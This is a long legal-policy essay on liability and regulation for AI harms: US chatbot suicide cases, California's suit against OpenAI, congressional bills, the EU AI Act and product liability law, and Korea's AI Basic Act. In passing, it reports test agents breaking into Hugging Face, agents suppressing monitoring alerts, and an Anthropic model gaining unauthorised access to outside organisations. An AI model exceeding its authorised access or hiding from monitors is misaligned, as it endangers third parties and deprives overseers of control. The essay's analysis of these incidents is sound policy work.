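The most important ruling so far came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

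The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. The company denies responsibility and says the teenager misused the product. OpenAI has also been sued over harm to someone other than the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, filed suit in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

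VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, report that courts are treating chatbots as products, not speech. They say developers probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot's answers are the company's own output. They wrote that by October 2026 AI cases were in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and were heading towards juries.

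These cases would help the victims of some catastrophes more than others. Conway's reasoning would extend fairly easily to an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers, because the agent has acted rather than expressed an idea. If a terrorist used a chatbot's instructions to make a pathogen, the claim would concern information, and the developer could raise the free-speech defence that Conway left open. The developer would also argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. The Adams case may show how judges treat a violent act that comes between a chatbot and the victim, but the chatbot allegedly deluded Adams's son, whereas a terrorist would have deliberately sought its help.

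A model's role in the harm would often be harder to prove, too. Families like Garcia's know which product was involved and can show the jury the conversations, whereas the victims of an epidemic might never learn that a model had helped cause it. No ruling for the families would solve the judgment-proof problem, either.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relies on two older, general laws. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that it admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing,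 but had publicly disclosed only 27.

His other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a typical example. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the theory is that OpenAI put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

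This theory could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk because it does not require a large loss to have occurred. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so an ordinary claim for damages might be small. Weil would have a jury award damages based on the disaster that such an incident could have become. Bonta instead wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, a court will in effect have written safety rules in advance, but for only one company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a related complaint to Boone, saying the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

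The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each misled user, a million such users would bring the total to $5 billion.

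SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. No one is known to have been hurt, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and the models were undergoing a cybersecurity test. Bonta can sue anyway because SB 53 leaves older laws in place.

Boone reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's own publications as evidence against it, citing the company's disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is close to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability punishes companies for investigating danger. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour in public warnings. But the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is also central to the deception claim, and OpenAI could have avoided that part of the claim by publishing more. The suit gives other developers a reason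 to fully disclose the incidents they find, but perhaps also a reason to search for them less thoroughly.

The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on either theory. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it will keep working with Bonta's office.

### Liability instead of regulation?

Two months before the suit, investors, officials and critics of the industry argued about the same choice. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, said in an interview that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, and attacked regulation. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, circulated the interview. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed about liability but denied that it was a reason to reject regulation. He pointed out that commercial aviation has both and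 would not be safe without rules on matters such as aircraft design.

Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, wrote that cars, aircraft, drugs and financial services have government standards, ways to verify compliance, duties to report and investigate incidents, and liability for both violations and harm. American AI law has only some of these. The state laws require reports and penalise violations, and tort law deals with harm, but no binding government standard sets how safe a frontier model must be, and only Illinois has provided for regular outside verification.

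Some parts of the aviation system may not work for AI. Engineers understand why aircraft crash much better than they understand why models misbehave, and Weil has argued that rules work best where good practice is already known. Reporting and investigation are easier to justify because they would help regulators learn what good practice is and give claimants some of the evidence they need.

Marcus went too far when he wrote that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. Garcia's claim survived under ordinary product liability law, without an AI statute, and ended in a settlement. He is closer to right about a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

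Mark Cuban, another investor, replied to Sacks that relying on liability assumes somebody can pass new AI laws or work out how to apply existing ones. The Trump administration has mostly chosen to use existing laws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent think these laws would be more effective than new rules, while Trump says the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to rely on. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how responsibility is divided between the company that built an agent and the customer who instructed it.

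The administration soon wanted more than lawsuits. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. A duty to report incidents to government is a form of regulation, even if it is announced in a statement and not written into law. No one has defined "incident", which makes the duty harder for companies to follow.

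### The bills in Congress

The Hugging Face break-in quickly led to many federal proposals. The table includes one earlier liability bill and the House draft described above. None is law, and any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Treat AI systems as products and let people sue for harm | Introduced in September 2025 |
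| House framework | Impose federal duties on catastrophic risk and suspend some state laws for three years | Draft released in June 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Have a federal agency publish standards and guidance on AI agents | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Require developers to be able to shut models down, and to report serious incidents | Introduced after the July break-in |
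| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, in civil and criminal law | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| Senate Commerce framework (Cantwell) | Address catastrophic risks through a comprehensive federal plan | Outline released on 7 October 2026 |

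The AI LEAD Act would write into federal law roughly what Judge Conway decided in Florida. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, says the bill would encourage companies to design their systems safely instead of rushing them to market. The bill is milder than Weil's plan. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", a standard of negligence, not strict liability.

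Hawley's newer bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower because it covers hacking incidents, but harsher because it adds criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It is part of a bipartisan push on 30 September by several senators, who argued that liability would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Shavell considers prison as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, but prosecutors would have to connect a particular person to an attack that nobody ordered.

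The CLAIM Act is aimed at people who never agreed to use the product, who have the strongest case for legal help because they could not have read the company's warnings or bargained over its terms. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the Act as an attempt by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her framework for catastrophic risk the same day. Together, the two plans come close to the division by size of harm that Shavell's theory supports.

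The AI Kill Switch Act revives the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That daily maximum is 20 times the largest penalty for a violation of SB 53. The Stop Rogue AI Act is much less strict, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards, guidelines and best practices, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even voluntary guidance could influence lawsuits, because a jury might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

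### Will courts get there first?

Law professors Kenneth Abraham (University of Virginia) and Catherine Sharkey (New York University) think courts can act sooner than regulators (*Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, podcast interview, 2026). This is plausible for ordinary injuries. Garcia could sue without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and judges have been adapting tort law to new machines since the railways.

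Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) proposes several approaches for different kinds of AI harm. It considers whether tort law can manage this variety and how far the availability of insurance should influence the liability that courts impose. If courts limited liability because insurance was scarce, as it is for AI catastrophes, liability could end up weakest where the possible losses are largest.

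Even if courts act before regulators, that is not enough for a catastrophe, because people usually can't claim damages until the harm has happened. California's suit shows that a state can ask a court to act after a near miss. But the suit required a state official with the power to demand documents from OpenAI, and he began investigating only after the agents had broken into another company.

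## Why did the European Union regulate AI but abandon its AI liability directive?

The European Union already had a law on frontier models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its regulator gained the power to enforce that law a few weeks later. The law, the AI Act of 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. A directive takes full effect only when each member state writes it into national law. The proposal never reached that stage, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Victims will have to rely on a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, and on each country's tort law.

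### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. It may involve harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since a model that manipulated millions of voters could qualify even if it caused no deaths.

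The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this class. That compute threshold is one-tenth of the American states', and it is also less rigid, because a developer whose model exceeds it can argue for an exception and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The criteria listed by Kierans and colleagues include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users. The power to add models partly answers Ball's complaint that compute thresholds miss dangerous models, although Kierans and colleagues find it unclear when the Commission would use it.

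Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need permission to release a model.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, decide before releasing a model whether its risks are acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. It proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, as in California, but European officials can challenge that standard.

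Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but does not give it immunity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

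### What officials can enforce in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) postponed much of the AI Act, but not its rules for frontier models. The delay covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants. Technical standards for those systems were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them.

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
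|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as unfair social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
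| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 |

One gap remains for general-purpose models. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line.

The Commission can demand information, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the invented AI company with $50 billion of assets had a turnover of $20 billion, it could face a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

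A fine of that size could change the company's decision about the $100 million precaution. Under strict liability alone, the precaution would cost the company $75 million a year more than it saved. A 1 in 8 chance each year of a $600 million fine for leaving it out would make up the difference. Officials could impose the fine before any disaster happened, but they would have to know that the precaution was needed.

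The AI Office may not have enough staff to supervise general-purpose AI models. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

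Even so, the EU has gone further than most places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that none of the others legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. But it also cites a comparison that found that the EU, like California, does not require developers to report near misses.

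### Do the rules cover a model under test?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a separate incident, in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

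The Commission may not have the authority to punish either company. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Yet Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission has a respectable argument that the Act applies, though no court has ruled on it.

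This may be the Act's most important open question for catastrophic risk, because a model can escape or help someone steal it before it goes on sale, and a company might use its most dangerous model only internally.

### What the liability directive would have done

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept the basic rule of national law that claimants must show somebody was at fault, but it would have made two parts of the case easier to prove.

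Suppose a developer skips a legally required check of the training data, and its recruitment system then wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant could first ask the developer for its records. If it refused, a court could order it to disclose them, provided she had enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the developer still refused, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care.

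She would then have to prove that the skipped check caused her rejection, which is very hard with an opaque system. The directive would have let the court presume that link if she showed that the developer had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output had caused her loss. The developer could have rebutted the presumption.

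These rules would have helped much less after a frontier-model disaster. The disclosure duty covered only high-risk systems, and the presumption of causation applied to other AI only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal's preamble also left out cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person decided to act on it, such as a terrorist following a chatbot's instructions. The presumption would have been more useful against the developer of an agent that attacked a hospital on its own.

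### Why did the Commission withdraw it?

The Commission's official reason, given in its 2025 work programme, was that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and it said it would consider whether to propose something else. By then the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive were law, so of the three, only the liability proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

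Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told members of the Parliament that she also wanted to enforce the existing digital rules before proposing new ones, and that a directive would have led to different rules in each country. The second reason is fair, but it is a better argument for turning the proposal into a regulation than for dropping it. The withdrawal also fitted a wider effort to make Europe more attractive to AI companies. It came on the day that US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology rules at a summit in Paris, although Virkkunen denied that American pressure had influenced the Commission.

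The Parliament was divided over the directive. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who handled it for another committee, had called the directive premature and unnecessary, partly because the new product liability rules were still untested.

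Timing probably explains much of why the EU abandoned the directive. Negotiators put the liability proposal aside until they finished the AI Act, and by the time they returned to it the political mood had turned against new rules. Liability law is also harder to harmonise than product rules, since each member state has its own long-established law of fault. In the same period, the EU made producers' liability considerably stricter, so it did not deliberately choose regulation over liability.

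### What the new product liability law covers

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive keeps liability strict and defines software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based services.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after its release. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new disclosure rights and presumptions that make this easier. A court will presume a defect if the producer withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm,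 or if it obviously malfunctions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules help claimants much as the abandoned proposal would have, and the directive does not require proof of fault.

Only individuals can claim, and only for losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Covington (2025) notes that the directive covers property damage of any amount. Member states can also no longer cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, a limit that could be as low as €70 million. But the directive excludes property used only for business. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim, so the rejected job applicant would have to rely on another law.

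The exclusion of businesses would matter in a catastrophe. Nearly two-thirds of the compensation TEPCO has paid for the Fukushima disaster has gone to businesses. If an AI disaster caused a similar pattern of losses, the affected businesses could not claim under the directive and would have to prove their cases under national tort law.

Producers have several defences, and the most important for frontier AI applies when the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover. Weil wants strict liability chiefly for dangers that nobody could have foreseen, and this defence may excuse a developer in those cases. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, not only on what the company knew, so skipping tests would not help a developer use it. Member states can restrict the defence in some circumstances.

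The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found in the summer of 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws, and the remaining twelve were further behind. Some of these countries may have caught up since. If a country misses the deadline, the directive does not by itself bind private companies there, so a victim may have to rely on the old law or seek compensation from the government for the delay.

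### Would it reach a frontier developer?

The answer depends on how the harm happened.

| What happens | Can victims use the directive against the developer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A medical device built on the model gives a patient the wrong dose | Probably | Showing that the model was defective, and not only the device |
| A chatbot's advice injures the person who asked for it | Perhaps | Whether the claim is about software or information |
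| A stranger uses a chatbot to make a pathogen | Doubtful | Whether a model that helps a criminal is defective |
| A model escapes during testing and damages a company's servers | No | The model was not on the market, and companies cannot claim |

When another company has built the model into its own product, the directive treats the model as a component. If a defect in the model made the device unsafe, the patient can sue both companies for the full loss. The model's developer can escape liability if the fault lay in the device's design or in instructions from the device's manufacturer, but it can't use a contract with the manufacturer to defeat the patient's claim.

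Harmful advice is a harder case, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper's health tip and leaving grated horseradish on her skin for about three hours. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would compare its chatbot to the newspaper. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot's answer came from software, which now counts as a product, rather than from a columnist. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway similarly distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in it.

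When a stranger misuses a model, one rule helps the victims. Someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce the producer's liability, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw in a heating system. But the victims must first show that the model was defective. The directive's preamble treats some misuse as foreseeable and gives a tired worker's carelessness as an example, but that is very different from a terrorist's deliberate deception.

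The AI Act might help the victims. If a developer had failed to test its model for biological dangers, they could argue that the model breached a mandatory safety rule and that the court should therefore presume a defect. The developer would reply that Article 55 regulates what companies do and sets no safety standard for the model itself. If judges accepted the victims' argument, regulation would strengthen liability, much as the theory of joint use recommends. The developer could still try to show that the terrorist would have succeeded without the model.

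The directive does not cover a model that someone publishes free of charge and outside any business activity. This exemption protects hobbyists and researchers, but a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers would have trouble relying on it.

### Does the present mix leave victims exposed?

Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, argued in *AI Liability in Europe* (2024) that regulation and liability should complement each other. The AI Act gives injured people little means of redress and may not give everyone involved enough reason to take care. For example, when a person supervises an AI system, liability can influence both the supervisor and the company that designed it. The abandoned directive would have covered claims against both, whereas the product liability rules mainly target producers.

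Before the withdrawal, the German law professor Philipp Hacker had called the Commission's two proposals "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. His 2024 impact assessment for the Parliament recommended a regulation covering all software, expressly including general-purpose AI, with strict liability for some systems. Such a regulation would have addressed Virkkunen's later objection about differing national rules.

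In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), another study for the Parliament, the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini favours strict liability for high-risk systems. A single operator would be responsible to the victim, so the victim would not need to work out which of several companies made the mistake. This would help a patient injured by a device with parts from five suppliers. It would do less for the victims of a disaster if the operator were a small business that had rented access to a frontier model.

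Hacker and Bertolini are right that current law leaves many victims exposed, particularly those who suffer discrimination or financial loss. But reviving the 2022 proposal would do little about catastrophes. It required no insurance and created no fund, so a developer with $50 billion would still have only that amount to pay victims.

The Parliament had suggested compulsory insurance in October 2020, in a draft law that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. But the draft capped the total payment for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system at €2 million, so if 1,000 people had died, each family would have received €2,000.

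## How far does Korea make the state responsible for AI risk?

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it gives the developers of the largest models duties that apply before any harm occurs. Korea's constitution also gives the government a reason to regulate these developers, because it requires the government to protect people from dangers that private parties create as well as avoid harming people itself.

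### A constitutional duty to protect

The idea that the state has a duty to protect comes from West Germany. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, holding that the state had to protect unborn life from other people and not only from its own officials. Three years later, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, the court applied this duty to dangerous technology and held that lawmakers did not have to rule out every conceivable accident. Once precautions had made a disaster practically unthinkable, citizens had to live with the remaining uncertainty.

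Article 10 of Korea's constitution obliges the state to guarantee fundamental rights, and Article 34 requires it to try to prevent disasters. The Korean Constitutional Court has read a duty much like the German one into these provisions, but it rarely finds a breach. In a 1997 case about a law that shielded many insured drivers from prosecution, it said the state breaches this duty only if it fails to provide even the minimum appropriate and effective protection. The court upheld that law, and it later upheld the 2008 rules for importing American beef, which protesters feared would spread mad cow disease. But in August 2024 it held that Korea's climate law protected people too little because it set no emissions targets for 2031 to 2049.

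A Korean court might therefore object if the government ignored a foreseeable AI catastrophe altogether. It would probably let lawmakers choose among licences, reporting duties and lawsuits, since any of these can protect people. The constitution makes the state responsible for having some adequate system, which is a weaker duty than managing the risk itself.

Korean writers on AI have begun to use this idea. In *Regulatory Governance for AI Safety*, Kim Yun-myung (2024) calls public safety a duty of the state and notes that scholars disagree about whether safety is a separate constitutional right or derives from the right to pursue happiness. Kim also draws on a right to secure computer systems that the German court recognised in 2008. That right mainly protects citizens' computers from the state, so it gives only weak support for requiring the state to police AI companies.

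*Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes* (2024), from the government-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute, similarly treats managing risks within the community as a central concern of public law. But the regulatory framework it proposes is also meant to promote technological growth and national competitiveness.

### What the Act asks of the state and of developers

Article 1 of the Act, in the unofficial translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines the same aims of protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness. Article 3, titled "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities" in the official translation by KLRI (2026), directs national and local government to respect AI companies' creativity, create an environment in which people can use AI safely, and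 help everyone adapt to the changes AI brings, but it does not make the state answerable for harm.

A later addition to Article 3 gives people who have difficulty using AI a say in policy. The government planned to include job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft changes to the enforcement decree. It was concerned that people who cannot afford powerful AI would fall behind. This also makes the state responsible for AI risk, but the responsibility is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

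Article 32 comes closest to regulating catastrophic risk. It applies to what Korean officials call high-performance AI, which the decree defines by three conditions. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, lists them:

- The system's training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

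A system must meet all three conditions, so the second and third can only narrow the law. A developer above the compute threshold can argue that its system is not risky enough to count, but officials cannot use the risk condition to cover a dangerous system below the threshold. The European Commission can bring in such systems. The third condition is also somewhat circular, because a company may have to assess its system's risk to find out whether the law requires that assessment. The government can, however, change the threshold by decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. Sangchul Park thinks the government should reconsider the threshold, because systems now gain much of their ability from computation after training.

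A developer that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides how developers should carry out these duties. The Act does not require an outside audit or the minister's approval before release. Article 32 also sets no deadline for reporting a particular accident, whereas New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours.

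The AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute, is partly responsible for spotting new dangers. Article 12 of the Act lets the minister use the institute to define and analyse risks, study ways of testing for them, and support the safety work that Article 32 requires. The institute also drafted the ministry's guideline on that work. If it finds a danger in a new area of use, the government can add that area by decree to the Act's list of high-impact uses. The process depends heavily on what developers disclose, because Article 32 requires them to do the testing.

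### Whom do the high-impact rules protect?

High-impact AI is a system that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending or policing. Under Article 34, a company that provides such a system must have a plan for managing risks, explain the system's results as far as technically feasible, protect users, have people oversee the system, and keep records of these measures.

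The ministry has interpreted this category narrowly. For example, its guideline covers hiring systems only if they are fully automated. The decree also exempts self-driving cars and nuclear facilities from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own sectors. The ministry said few uses other than highly automated cars currently qualify. Even so, Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor, has criticized the definition as unclear (Financial News, 2026).

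Sangchul Park points out that Korea's Act largely overlooks the people affected by AI decisions. Suppose a developer makes hiring software, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it to reject an applicant. European law gives the developer and the employer duties meant to protect the applicant. In Korea, the ministry decided that the employer is a "user" because it wanted to spare ordinary businesses from regulation. The developer and the start-up must therefore protect the employer, even though it could have protected itself by contract. The ministry's guidelines recommend considering people in the applicant's position, but they don't bind the courts.

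The mistake also matters outside hiring. If software fails at a water treatment plant, its user is the plant's operator, not the people who drink the water. Article 32 avoids this problem because it requires developers to reduce risks without limiting that duty to risks to particular people.

The Act's only duty expressly concerned with people's fundamental rights is in Article 35, which requires companies only to make an effort to carry out an impact assessment. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which may persuade more companies to carry out assessments than the legal wording does.

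### What can the ministry do to a company that disobeys?

Article 40 lets the ministry demand documents and inspect a company's premises when it suspects a breach. As DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains, the minister can then order the company to correct the breach or suspend the conduct. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

| Duty | What happens if a company ignores it |
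|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | A fine |
| Label AI-generated output | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Manage the risks of high-performance AI and report the results | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Manage the risks of high-impact AI | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Assess the impact of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | No order or fine |
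| Appoint a representative in Korea (large foreign companies) | A fine |

Fines this small will not change a frontier developer's decisions. In the earlier example, the company was $75 million a year better off skipping the precaution against a $1 trillion disaster. The ministry would have to fine it 3,750 times a year to cancel that gain. Obeying a suspension order could cost the company much more, but disobeying would cost it only another $20,000, plus any damage to its business from a public fight with a government.

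For now, the ministry is mostly not using even these powers. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* reports that the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, so enforcement so far has mainly consisted of guidance. During this period, the ministry will generally investigate only after serious harm has occurred, when a court could also act.

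### What the Act leaves to the courts

The AI Basic Act does not create a right to compensation. An injured person has to rely on the Civil Code or the Product Liability Act, both of which predate modern AI.

Article 750 of the Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause unlawfully, whether deliberately or through negligence. The Product Liability Act requires no proof of negligence, but it defines products as movable property. Kim explains that this excludes software and other intangible goods. Someone whose arm is broken by a robot with faulty built-in software can argue that the robot was defective, but someone harmed by a website chatbot's dangerous medical advice has no movable product to base a claim on under the Act.

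Kim would close this gap by extending the Product Liability Act to AI or by adding a safety duty to information technology laws. Kim favours both strict liability, which applies without fault, and a reversed burden of proof. Kim sometimes treats these as a single reform, but a developer with excellent records might be little affected by a reversed burden of proof and still have good reason to fear strict liability.

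Kim would also consider removing the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was sold. The revised European directive generally keeps this defence, so removing it would make Korea stricter than the EU on the unforeseeable dangers that worry Weil most. But Kim wants regulation to cover services built on AI models, not the models themselves. That would leave nobody supervising a model that escaped during testing, before it became part of any service.

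Park Sin-uk (2025), in *The implications of recent artificial intelligence laws for private law*, thinks that damages claims based directly on a breach of the AI Basic Act are very unlikely to succeed. Park points out that Korea has no equivalent of section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, which makes anyone who breaks a law meant to protect others pay for the resulting harm. A Korean claimant could still present the breach as evidence of negligence under Article 750. Even that would be difficult for a job applicant, because the developer could reply that the Act required it to protect the employer rather than the applicant.

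Park Sin-uk adds that the new European directive differs so much from Korea's Product Liability Act that the two are no longer easy to compare. Korea could have reformed its own law earlier through a bill that lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability*, the bill set out duties for the state and companies, rights for users and a mediation procedure for disputes.

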